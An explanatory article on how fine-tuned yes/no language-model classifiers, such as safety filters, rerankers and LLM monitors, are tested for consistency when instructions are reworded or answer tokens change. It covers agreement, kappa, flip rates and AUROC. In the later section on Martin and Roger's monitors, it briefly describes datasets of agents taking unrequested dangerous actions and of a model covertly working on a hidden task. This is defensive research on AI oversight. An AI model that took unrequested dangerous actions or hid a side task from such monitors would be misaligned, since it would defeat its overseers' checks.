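# Do fine-tuned yes/no classifiers stay consistent when the prompt is reworded or the answer tokens change?

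## How a language model becomes a yes/no classifier

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Chatbots pick one of these tokens, append it to the text and repeat. The same model can also work as a yes/no classifier, which gives one of two answers to a question about a text. The prompt contains the text and the question, and the answer comes from the probabilities for the next token.

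Developers use such classifiers for several jobs. *ShieldGemma* (Google's ShieldGemma Team, 2024) presents safety filters that answer whether a message breaks a stated rule, such as one against hate speech. *Yuanbao-Reranker* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to sort search results by answering whether each document meets the query. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) studies classifiers that flag harmful requests from users and dangerous actions by AI agents. Developers often just write a prompt, but they can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task. Fine-tuning usually makes the classifier more accurate on prompts like those in training, but its effect on other prompts is less obvious.

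### Instruction, input text and answer tokens

Suppose an online service needs to know whether a message asks for help with fraud. Its prompt might be:

> Decide whether the following message asks for help with fraud.
>
> Message: "Write an email that looks as if it came from my neighbour's bank and tells her to confirm her password."
>
> If it does, respond with "1". If it does not, respond with "0".

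The *instruction* is the part that states the question or criterion, here whether the message asks for help with fraud. The *input text* is the message that the classifier judges. The *answer tokens* are the words or digits that stand for the two classes, here "1" and "0". Each can change while the others stay as they are:

| Change to the prompt | New wording | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | As above | "1" |
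| Instruction, same meaning | "Is the writer of this message trying to get assistance in committing fraud?" | "1" |
| Instruction, new question | "Decide whether the following message is in French." | "0" |
| Input text, same meaning | "I need a mail my neighbour will take for one from her bank, telling her to confirm her password." | "1" |
| Input text, new content | "My neighbour's bank emailed her to ask for her password. How can she tell if it's fake?" | "0" |
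| Answer tokens | "If it does, respond with 'yes'. If it does not, respond with 'no'." | "yes" |

Real prompts are longer but have the same parts. Martin and Roger's prompt for cyber harm covers phishing emails, fake login pages and scams. It lists kinds of request to block and kinds to allow, gives the conversation, and then tells the model to respond with "1" or "0". *Shieldstral* (2026), which describes a safety classifier with 3 billion parameters, splits the prompt into a general framing (including how strict to be), a yes/no question and a document. The framing and the question together make up the instruction.

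Answer tokens also differ between systems. *ShieldGemma* uses "Yes" and "No", *Yuanbao-Reranker* uses "yes" and "no", and Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, uses "Relevant" and "Irrelevant". Capitalization matters because a model's vocabulary normally has separate tokens for "Yes" and "yes", each with its own probability.

Rewording a question can't always be clearly distinguished from asking a new one. One of Choi's instructions is to judge whether a passage answers a search query, while another is to accept only a passage that answers it directly and substantially. Both describe the same task, but a borderline passage could fairly get a different label under each. A changed answer is therefore a fault only to the extent that the two wordings mean the same thing.

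### From two probabilities to a class

Say that the model, given the fraud prompt, puts a probability of 0.60 on "1" and 0.20 on "0", and spreads the remaining 0.20 over all other tokens. The *normalised probability* ignores those other tokens:

p = P(1) / (P(1) + P(0)) = 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75

The *log-odds score* is the log-probability of the positive answer token minus that of the negative one:

s = log P(1) − log P(0) = log 3 ≈ 1.10

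The probability p and the log-odds score s determine each other, because p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). This function, the sigmoid, turns a score of 0 into a probability of 0.5, and a higher score always gives a higher probability. Many papers instead write the score as the difference between two logits, the raw scores that a model computes for all tokens before it converts them into probabilities. The two forms are equal because converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from every logit. Xu and colleagues rank documents by this difference directly. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026), on search over images and video as well as text, passes it through the sigmoid first, which doesn't change the order of the documents.

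A threshold turns the score into a class. *Shieldstral* uses a threshold of 0.5, so the example message counts as a request for help with fraud. A service that wanted fewer false alarms might set the threshold at 0.8, and then the same message would not be flagged.

Normalising discards the total probability of the two answers. If "1" and "0" had probabilities of only 0.006 and 0.002, p would still be 0.75, although the model would almost certainly have written something else. *ShieldGemma* includes an optional correction that adds a constant to the probability of each answer before dividing. With a constant of 0.1, the original example gives 0.70 and the low-probability one gives 0.51. *ShieldGemma*'s published benchmark results use a constant of zero, which gives the plain normalised probability.

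All this assumes that the model answers immediately. Martin and Roger point out that when the model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of the final "1" or "0" no longer measures its confidence, so in that case they ask it for a score from 0 to 100 instead.

Researchers often report AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate the classes without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) describes this rank-based measure as unaffected by any transformation that keeps the order of the scores. A rewording that added 2 to every log-odds score would therefore leave AUROC unchanged, even if it pushed many messages over the threshold.

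### Training on a single token

Supervised fine-tuning trains a yes/no classifier on labelled examples, each a complete prompt followed by the correct answer token. In ordinary language-model training, the prediction of every token contributes to the loss, the number that training reduces. For the classifier, developers *mask* the prompt, so the model still processes all of it but only the prediction at the answer position contributes to the loss. Both Xu and colleagues and Martin and Roger train this way.

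The loss for one example is −log P(correct token). If the correct answer to the fraud prompt is "1", which has a probability of 0.60, the loss is 0.51. If the correct answer is "0", which has a probability of 0.20, the loss is 1.61. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce this loss over many examples.

This loss compares the correct token with the entire vocabulary and not just with the other answer. For a positive example it splits into two terms:

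−log P(1) = −log p − log (P(1) + P(0))

In the example, the loss of 0.51 is the sum of 0.29 and 0.22. The model can reduce the 0.29 by favouring "1" over "0". It can reduce the 0.22 by moving probability onto "1" and "0" from all other tokens, including "yes" and "no". The loss does not reward putting "yes" above "no" for a fraudulent message. If a classifier trained on digits also gives good answers in words, that ability came from the original model or carried over from the training on digits.

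Updating all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory, so developers often train a *low-rank adapter* instead. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method. A language model consists largely of big matrices of weights. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA (up to a scaling constant). If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 32, the setting that Martin and Roger chose, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, and together they contain about 262,000 weights, or 1.6% as many. B starts as all zeros, so before training the model behaves exactly as it did without the adapter.

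LoRA seems to lose little quality compared with full fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret*, by Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers fine-tuning tools, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and that it worked better when applied to all of a model's layers than to the attention layers alone. But using a small adapter does not guarantee that the model learns a sensible rule. The adapter is active for every prompt, including prompts unlike any in training, and its effect on those depends on weights that were fitted to the training examples.

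### What the training examples leave open

According to Choi, it is common to fine-tune on a single instruction that stays fixed throughout. Suppose the developers of the fraud classifier do this. They collect several thousand messages, all either requests for help with fraud or entirely harmless, and they put every one of them into the same prompt with the same two answer tokens. At least four rules then fit the data perfectly:

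| Rule the model might have learned | Fraud request, training prompt | Request for help with stalking, training prompt | Fraud request, reworded instruction or new answer tokens | English fraud request, "Is this in French?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question in the prompt | Positive | Negative | Positive | Negative |
| Judge fraud, whatever the question | Positive | Negative | Positive | Positive |
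| Judge harm in general | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| After this exact string, output "1" for texts like these | Positive | Negative | As before training | As before training |

Only the "Fraud request, training prompt" column resembles the training data, and the four rules give the same answers there. They therefore have the same loss, which gives no basis for choosing between them. Testing on held-out messages doesn't distinguish them either, because those messages come from the same collection and use the same prompt. A classifier could score 99% on that test under any of the four rules.

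*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its usual name. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In its simplest example, a neural network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were larger and always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore have used shape, the number of white pixels or position. It did very well on new pictures made in the same way but dropped to random guessing when the positions changed, which showed that it had used position. Testing it on any number of pictures with the old positions would not have revealed this. The paper concludes that "data alone rarely constrains a model sufficiently".

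Text classifiers take shortcuts as well, though a pattern in the data does not prove that a model relies on it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied MNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs labeled for whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. In MNLI, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction", with an odds ratio of 2.86. To test whether models used such patterns, they edited each pattern out of the text while keeping the meaning, and measured how much the prediction changed. They confirmed nine of ten candidate patterns for BERT, an older language model, but only six for RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same data. On a sentiment task, they found patterns in the data but no model that used them.

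The rule a model learns therefore depends on more than the examples. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, and such models can behave quite differently elsewhere. They found that two training runs identical except for the random seed could produce models with different shortcuts. A good result for one fraud classifier is thus weaker evidence about the next one, even if the developers repeat the training procedure exactly.

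In the *UNMASK* experiments, the suspect patterns were in the input text. A fraud classifier could have the same problem if it learned to flag every message containing the word "password". A fixed prompt makes another shortcut possible. Because the instruction is identical in every example, it doesn't help distinguish positive examples from negative ones, and a model can reach a low loss without using the instruction's meaning. Martin and Roger link some of the failures they found to shortcut learning because the model had inferred its task from the training data instead of the prompt.

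The star-and-moon network, however, was trained from scratch, whereas a fine-tuned classifier starts as a language model that can already follow instructions in many wordings, and its adapter starts at zero. The smallest change that fits the examples may well improve how the model recognises fraud and leave its ability to read instructions intact. That seems plausible, but it is a guess about what training tends to find, and it needs experimental evidence.

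Those experiments need to measure whether a fine-tuned classifier keeps giving the right answers when someone rewords the instruction or the input text, swaps the answer tokens or asks a different question, and whether it is more consistent than the same model was before training. A classifier could do well after training only because the original model was already consistent, or it could fall short and still be a large improvement. As Choi notes, the stability of a fine-tuned model does not by itself show what fine-tuning changed, so the comparison requires running the same test on the same model before and after training.

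## How to test and score consistency

To run this before-and-after comparison on the fraud classifier, developers need paraphrases of the instruction and a set of messages with known answers.

### Running the test

Researchers usually have a language model draft the paraphrases and then screen the drafts. Choi had GPT-5.5 generate candidates, checked them by hand, revised those that added a requirement or shifted the meaning, and finalized the set before testing any model on it. Researchers who finalize the set after seeing results may find reasons to discard the paraphrases on which the classifier did badly.

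The screening should establish that the correct answer stays the same for every message. This is stricter than checking that two instructions sound alike. "Does this message ask for help with fraud?" and "Is this message about fraud?" share most of their words, but a fraud victim's request for advice is a "0" for the first and a "1" for the second. For *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which presents a paraphrase generator, annotators accepted a pair only if the rewording preserved the key entities, relations and conditions, and whatever determines the answer. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which tests whether models attend first to a living being or to an object, checked each rewrite for the same meaning, the same constraints, natural English and a substantial change of wording, and kept 262 of 285. Requiring a substantial change matters because a paraphrase that only moves a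 comma would make almost any classifier look consistent.

A classifier may do well on certain wordings because it saw them in training, so the developers reserve some paraphrases for the test. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) trained on five prompt formats for one task and tested on five others. None of Choi's ten test instructions matches a training instruction exactly, but some are close. For example, one test instruction is "Does the passage answer the query?", and a training instruction includes "decide whether the passage answers the query". A test with such similar instructions measures consistency under small changes of wording better than under large ones.

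The test messages must also be new to the model, and both versions of the model must get the same messages and paraphrases. The method of reading the answers must stay fixed too. *Forced choice* compares the probabilities of the allowed answers, while *free generation* lets the model write an answer that a program then parses. Choi found that these two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

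Some answers change when the same prompt is rerun. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge which of two models had answered better on 500 prompts, at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness. Rerunning the unchanged setup moved the total score by only about one point, but the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of the prompts. If Yorke had reworded the instruction between runs, the rewording would have looked like the cause. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of 880 items for language models that act as judges, therefore compares a judge's agreement across wordings with its agreement across repeats of the same wording. A yes/no classifier that answers with a single token on the developers' own machine should vary much less, but a repeat run is a quick way to check.

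The developers then need to know how much of a measured change could be due to chance. Choi used a *paired bootstrap* for this. Applied to the fraud classifier, a program draws messages at random from the test set, with replacement, so a message can appear more than once, until it has a new set of the same size. For each message drawn, it includes the answers to every paraphrase from both before and after training. It recalculates the change in consistency on this new set and repeats the procedure 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval.

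Keeping each message's answers from before and after training together usually narrows the interval. Suppose two wordings led to different classes for 20% of 500 messages before training and 8% after. If the two versions of the model were tested on different messages, the 12-point improvement would have a margin of error of about 4.2 points. With the same messages, the margin could be as small as 2.8 points, which happens if every message with a disagreement after training also had one before.

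This interval only covers uncertainty from the choice of messages. Another set of paraphrases, or another training run with a different random seed, might give a different result. Choi trained each model with three seeds, which is enough to check whether the runs show an effect in the same direction but, as Choi acknowledges, too few to tell us much about the variation between runs.

### Invariance tests and directional tests

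Paraphrases test whether the answer stays the same when it should. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) called this an *invariance test* and added a *directional test*, in which a change to the input should move the answer in a known direction. They tried both on software that rates the sentiment of tweets to airlines. Replacing one place name with another should not affect the rating, but Google's commercial model failed the invariance test on 20.8% of tweets. Adding a sentence such as "You are lame." should not make a tweet more positive, yet the same model rated 34.6% of the tweets noticeably more positive. Neither test needs labelled data, because both compare a model's answers with each other.

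Ribeiro and colleagues changed the input text. Developers can also change a yes/no classifier's instruction. An invariance test rewords the question, and a directional test replaces it with one that has a different correct answer.

Invariance tests on the instruction have a serious blind spot. Write the classifier as a function f(I, x) of the instruction I and the message x. A classifier that ignores its instruction computes some function g(x) of the message alone, so for any two instructions:

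f(I₁, x) = g(x) = f(I₂, x)

A classifier that ignores its instructions will pass every invariance test on them, no matter how many paraphrases the developers write. Its answers never change when the instructions are reworded, so its accuracy is also the same under every paraphrase. This happens with a classifier that learned to judge fraud whatever the question, and also with a broken one that always outputs "0".

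To expose the problem with a directional test, the developers could ask whether the message is in French, or reverse the criterion so that "1" means that the message does *not* ask for help with fraud. If a classifier with 95% accuracy ignores the reversal, its accuracy drops to 5%. An AUROC of 0.98 drops to 0.02, because every pair of messages that it used to rank correctly now counts as wrong. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports such failures. Reversing a grading criterion reversed the judge's verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one set of responses and 32.2% for another.

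Directional tests need examples with both answers. If a fraud classifier is asked whether a message is in French, an English fraud request will catch a classifier that still judges fraud, but miss one that always outputs "0". A harmless message in French will catch both, but miss one that always outputs "1". A wrong answer could also mean that the new question is hard. Running the model from before fine-tuning helps here too, because if that model answers correctly, fine-tuning probably caused the error.

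### Comparing answers one by one

*Agreement* is the share of examples that receive the same class under two prompts. With more than two prompts, researchers average over all pairs. If n₁ of V prompts give "1" for a message and n₀ give "0", the probability that two randomly chosen prompts agree on it is:

P = [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₀(n₀ − 1)] / [V(V − 1)]

Hejabi and colleagues average this over all examples. Other studies report the share of answers that match the most common answer. The *label flip rate* is the share of examples for which at least one paraphrase changes the class. The same answers can look quite different under these measures:

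| Answers to one message under ten prompts | Pairwise agreement | Share matching the majority | Counts as a flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | No |
| 9 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 7 to 3 | 0.53 | 0.70 | Yes |
| 5 to 5 | 0.44 | 0.50 | Yes |

An example counts the same toward the flip rate whether one answer differs or the answers split evenly, so the rate also grows with the number of paraphrases. If every paraphrase had an independent 3% chance of changing the class, 14% of examples would flip with five paraphrases and 37% with fifteen. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of paraphrases are therefore not comparable. Within one study, the choice of measure may matter less. *PSF-Med* (2026), which tests medical models that answer questions about images, compares each paraphrase with an original question. On 500 questions, this flip rate had a correlation of 0.94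 with disagreement over all pairs, and both measures ranked the models in the same order.

Averages of flip rates can also mislead. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested safety classifiers on reworded chatbot responses. They grouped the responses by the classifier's original score and reported a flip rate for each group. For the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA Guard, the rate was 50% for responses scored as confidently unsafe, 83% for ambiguous ones and 0.25% for confidently safe ones. The reported average of 44.5% is the plain mean of these three rates and ignores group size. If most responses were scored as confidently safe, far fewer than 44.5% of all labels flipped.

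Agreement and flip rates also don't measure whether the answers are right. Hejabi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on a dataset that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its pairwise agreement was 85%, but its mean F1, a measure of accuracy that approaches zero when a classifier misses most positive examples, was only 11 out of 100. A model that answers "no" to almost every question would produce this combination. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) addresses this with *strict accuracy*, the share of questions a model gets right under every paraphrase. *The Wording Effect* (2026) counts flips from right to wrong separately from flips from wrong to right.

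*Cohen's kappa* corrects the agreement between two prompts for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two prompts would reach if each assigned classes at random in its usual proportions. *Fleiss' kappa* works for any number of prompts. Its observed agreement is the average over all pairs of prompts, and its expected agreement is the sum of the squared overall class shares. On both statistics, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

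Kappa depends heavily on how common each class is. If two wordings agree on 92% of messages and the classifier flags half of the messages under each wording, the expected agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.84. If it flags only 5% under each, which may be more realistic for fraud, the expected agreement is 0.905 and kappa is 0.16. Hejabi and colleagues left out Fleiss' kappa because of this dependence and reported agreement together with F1. The low kappa is still informative, because in the 5% case only a fifth of the messages flagged under one wording are also flagged under the other, despite the 92% agreement.

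### Comparing overall performance

*Instruction sensitivity*, as Choi defines it, is the standard deviation of a model's overall performance across paraphrased instructions:

S = √[ Σ (Mₖ − M̄)² / (K − 1) ]

Here Mₖ is the performance with the k-th of K instructions, and M̄ is the average. Performance can be accuracy, AUROC or a measure of ranking quality. This helps someone who has to pick one prompt see how much the choice matters.

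However, the spread in accuracy misses changes that cancel out. Suppose the fraud classifier labels the same 100 messages under two wordings. It gets messages 1 to 10 wrong under one wording and messages 11 to 20 wrong under the other. Accuracy is 90% both times, so the spread is zero, but the answers differ on 20 messages, so agreement is only 80%. In general, if two prompts have the same accuracy a, and a is at least 0.5, their agreement can be anywhere between 2a − 1 and 1.

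A real model's accuracy can also stay nearly constant across prompts while the questions it gets right change. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma-2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, on multiple-choice science questions. The standard deviation of its accuracy across 12 prompt templates was only 0.005. Human annotators checked its answers to 50 of the questions. For 86% of these questions, its correctness was the same under all 12 templates. For the other 14%, its correctness changed at least once, but these changes nearly cancelled out in the overall accuracy.

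AUROC does not change when a rewording shifts every score by the same amount. Suppose five harmless messages have log-odds scores of −4, −3, −1.5, −1 and −0.5, and five fraud requests have scores above zero. A rewording then adds 2 to every score. AUROC stays at 1, but three of the harmless messages now have scores of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so the classifier flags them at the usual threshold of 0. Accuracy falls from 100% to 70%, and so does agreement with the original wording. Raising the threshold by 2 would fix this, so the shift is a milder fault than a change in the order of the scores, but developers who look only at AUROC would not know to adjust the threshold.

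Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, proposed an index that works with probabilities instead of classes. It measures how much the probability of the model's answer to one prompt changes when another wording replaces that prompt. For N wordings x₁ to x_N of the same prompt, with yⱼ as the model's answer to xⱼ and Lⱼ as the number of tokens in that answer, the formula is:

ψ = 1 / [N(N − 1)] · Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 / Lⱼ) · | log [ P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ) ] |

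POSIX is the average of ψ over all examples. Most yes/no classifiers answer with one token, so L is 1. The index registers changes in confidence that leave the class as it is, which agreement and flip rates miss. But for a classifier it can get the priorities wrong:

| P("1") and P("0"), first wording | P("1") and P("0"), second wording | Does the class change? | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.90 and 0.10 | No | 0.41 |
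| 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.48 and 0.52 | Yes | 0.08 |

POSIX also doesn't take into account which answer is correct, and it requires access to token probabilities. Chatterjee and colleagues designed it partly because the spread in accuracy can be the same whether a model repeats one wrong answer or gives a different wrong answer each time. This limitation matters less for yes/no questions, which have only one wrong answer.

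General training to follow instructions does not reliably make models less sensitive to wording, at least as measured by POSIX, an index on which higher scores mean more sensitivity. On multiple-choice questions with paraphrased prompts, OLMo-7B's score rose from 0.19 for the base model to 0.83 for the version trained to follow instructions, while Llama-2-7B's fell slightly, from 0.16 to 0.14.

### Agreement rises with accuracy

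With two classes, two answers to the same question agree exactly when both are right or both are wrong. If a classifier has accuracy a under each of two wordings, and its errors under one are independent of its errors under the other, then:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) used the general form of this baseline, which allows for two different accuracies, to compare the errors of neural networks with those of people. The baseline is 0.58 at an accuracy of 0.70 and 0.905 at an accuracy of 0.95. So if fine-tuning raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.95, agreement can rise by more than 30 percentage points while the errors remain as unrelated as before. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models with people, concludes that raw overlap "mostly restates accuracy".

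Now suppose the developers of the fraud classifier measure an agreement of 0.80 before training and 0.92 after, with these same accuracies. When the answers under the two wordings disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Before training, they disagree on 20% of messages, so the classifier is wrong under only the first wording on 10% and under only the second on another 10%. It is wrong on 30% in total under each wording, so it is wrong under both on 20%. After training, the answers disagree on 8% of messages, so the classifier is wrong under only one wording on 4% for each. It is wrong on 5% in total under each wording, so it is wrong under both on 1%.

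| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right under both wordings | 60% | 91% |
| Wrong under exactly one | 20% | 8% |
| Wrong under both | 20% | 1% |
| Part of each wording's errors that is shared | 2/3 | 1/5 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Expected with independent errors | 0.58 | 0.905 |
| Kappa for errors | 0.52 | 0.16 |

Training removed nearly all of the errors that occurred under both wordings, but only 60% of those that occurred under just one. A larger share of the remaining errors therefore occurs under only one wording, even though the answers to the two wordings agree more often than before.

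The kappa in the last row uses the same formula as before but compares which answers are correct instead of which class they name. Geirhos and colleagues call it *error consistency*. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret it by treating each message's result under one wording, right or wrong, as either copied from the other wording or drawn independently. If both wordings have the same accuracy, kappa is the share of results that are copied, here 52% before training and 16% after.

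Which number matters depends on the question. For a company that only wants fewer contradictory decisions, the drop from 20 to 8 per 100 messages is a clear improvement. But the rise in agreement is not evidence that the classifier has become better at treating different wordings alike, because the gain in accuracy could explain the whole rise.

Kappa for errors is least reliable near perfect accuracy, which is what developers hope a fine-tuned classifier will reach. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, confidence intervals were still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, and small samples tended to underestimate kappa when accuracy was near perfect. If one wording produces no errors, kappa is zero however many errors the other produces. With 500 messages in the example above, the value of 0.16 would be based on only five shared errors. A useful test set therefore needs many messages that are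 still hard for the fine-tuned model.

### False alarms

A classifier may appear inconsistent because a paraphrase changed the meaning of the question. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) acknowledges that its model-written paraphrases sometimes drifted in meaning, which may explain part of the brittleness it measured. Human checks don't always catch this. In *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) had one author check every paraphrase and adjusted about 7% of them. Yet their sample question about whether higher education should be free for students has a paraphrase about "publicly funded college education". Someone could support public funding and still want students to pay a fee, so answering "no" to the original and "yes" to the paraphrase would not be a contradiction.

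An invariance test can use any change that keeps the correct answer the same, even if the new text is not a paraphrase. Pinneri and Louizos describe a safety classifier that scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." as 0.98 safe and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." as 0.41. The sentences differ in meaning because the second implies that the user asked for something unsafe. But both are harmless refusals, so the change from safe to unsafe is still an error.

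Answer parsing is another source of false alarms. Hua and colleagues argue that it explains much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier studies. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. When they scored Gemma-2 on the science questions by comparing the log-likelihoods of the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When they instead let the model write its answer and had another language model judge whether it matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. For mathematics problems, a careful rule-based parser that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the language-model judge's.

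This argument applies only partly to yes/no classifiers. A benchmark is supposed to measure what a model knows, so if it misses correct answers in an unexpected form, the benchmark is at fault. A deployed classifier's output is the comparison of two probabilities, so if a rewording makes the model favour "Yes" while the program compares "yes" with "no", the resulting errors affect real decisions. Developers can look for this problem by checking whether the total probability of the two answer tokens drops under some prompts. The human annotations also suggest that some of the sensitivity is real. Over samples from all six benchmarks, correctness was the same under all 12 templates for only 73% of questions.

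If the model writes its answer, developers should report compliance with the output format separately from agreement on the class. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) asked eight open models to sort 4,000 news articles into four categories and reply in JSON, a structured data format. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave readable JSON in 98.6% of replies with the base prompt, but in only 31.2% with one paraphrase. When the researchers also extracted the category from malformed replies, the model's choices remained largely the same, with agreement often above 90%. Counting every unreadable reply as wrong would have made a formatting problem look like a failure to classify.

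Dropping replies that can't be read as yes or no is not safe either. If a model answers "yes" to one wording and "cannot determine" to another, leaving out the second answer hides an inconsistency. *PSF-Med* excluded 3.2% to 8.7% of each model's responses, mostly because the model hedged, refused or went off topic.

### Baselines without task-specific training

Alhetelah and Ahmad asked five models 200 opinion questions, each with five paraphrases, and allowed only "Yes", "No" or "Neither" as answers. DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched their own majority answer about 90% to 91% of the time, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 3 70B did so less often. But a model could score 90% on this measure and still contradict itself on half of the questions, if it split four to one on those and gave the same answer to all five paraphrases of the rest. Its pairwise agreement would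 be 80%.

Cohen's kappa between the answers to original and reworded questions ranged from 0.307 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.665 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 3 70B (0.312) probably scored low because they gave the same answer to most questions, which makes high raw agreement easy to reach by chance. The study can't separate consistency from accuracy because opinion questions have no correct answers.

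There is little evidence on newer models. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and two other models each gave the same binary moral verdict on 9 or 10 of 10 pairs of paraphrases. With so few pairs, the uncertainty is about 20 percentage points either way, so this doesn't establish an improvement on the older models. A larger test in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) used Qwen3.5-397B to judge which opinion a chatbot had expressed. The judge gave the same verdict on 275 of 299 conversations (92.0%) after its prompt was changed to use a different output format and ask for reasons before the verdict. Some of the disagreements may be the kind of variation that Yorke found between identical runs. *JudgeSense* corrects for that variation and still found that rewording reduced agreement on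 all four of its tasks, averaged over 25 judges. The drop was 0.181 on a task with an ordinal scale and at most 0.057 on the others.

The small models that developers often fine-tune start out less consistent. On a yes/no task about whether one sentence follows from another, Hejabi and colleagues measured a pairwise agreement of 85% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 77% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On the word-meaning task, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached only 59%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), a medical model had a flip rate of 14.6% (23 of 158 yes/no questions about medical images) before any consistency training.

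## Harm classifiers trained on "1" and "0", tested on "yes" and "no"

Martin and Roger made this before-and-after comparison. They fine-tuned models to answer "1" or "0", then tried rewording the instruction, replacing the answer tokens with "yes" and "no", and making both changes at once.

### Models, data and training

They used Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, in sizes of 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters. Each model has two modes. In thinking mode it writes out its reasoning before answering, and in what Martin and Roger call instruct mode it answers immediately. They trained and tested the single-token classifiers in instruct mode. Each of their five datasets comes with its own question:

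| Dataset | Input texts | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber harm | 50,000 synthetic conversations | Does the user want help with causing cyber harm? |
| Chemical harm | 50,000 synthetic conversations | Does the user want help with causing chemical harm? |
| ControlArena | 4,000 transcripts of AI agents at work | Did the agent take a dangerous action that the user had not requested? |
| IMDB | 25,000 film reviews | Is the review positive? |
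| Covert Reasoning | 1,500 records of a model's reasoning about biology questions | Was the model also working on an unrelated task? |

A language model wrote the cyber-harm conversations from lists of invented users and scenarios, with instructions to avoid borderline cases. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded every conversation, and Martin and Roger used the grades to filter the set.

Martin and Roger masked everything except the final "1" or "0" from the loss and trained rank-32 adapters on all attention and MLP layers. The scaling constant was 1, so the adapted weights are exactly W + BA. They used batches of 64 examples and an initial learning rate of 0.0001. They found that the learning rate mattered a lot and chose the value that worked best on the ControlArena test set. This may make their ControlArena results slightly optimistic, but it matters less when comparing two prompts on the same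 trained classifier.

They mainly report AUROC, based on the normalised probability of "1". For very strong classifiers, they restrict it to false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, the range that matters for a system that checks many harmless conversations.

### A new wording and new answer tokens

The trained classifier performed as well with a paraphrased instruction as with the one from training. It also performed as well answering "yes" or "no" as answering "1" or "0". On individual examples, its digit and word answers were more consistent with each other than the untrained model's, including with the paraphrased instruction. Martin and Roger show these results only in charts, and their text doesn't specify the training task for this test or how they measured consistency.

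This is good evidence that the classifier learned more than to output "1" for certain texts after one exact prompt. If it had learned only that, it would have performed no better than the untrained model once the prompt changed. The training answers were all digits, so the improvement on "yes" and "no" must have carried over from training on "1" and "0".

More consistency between answer formats would be useful, because models without this training can be quite inconsistent. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), changing a neutral A-or-B question in English into a yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that current models, including reasoning models, can have an extreme preference for one answer, which is "yes" for some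 models and "no" for others.

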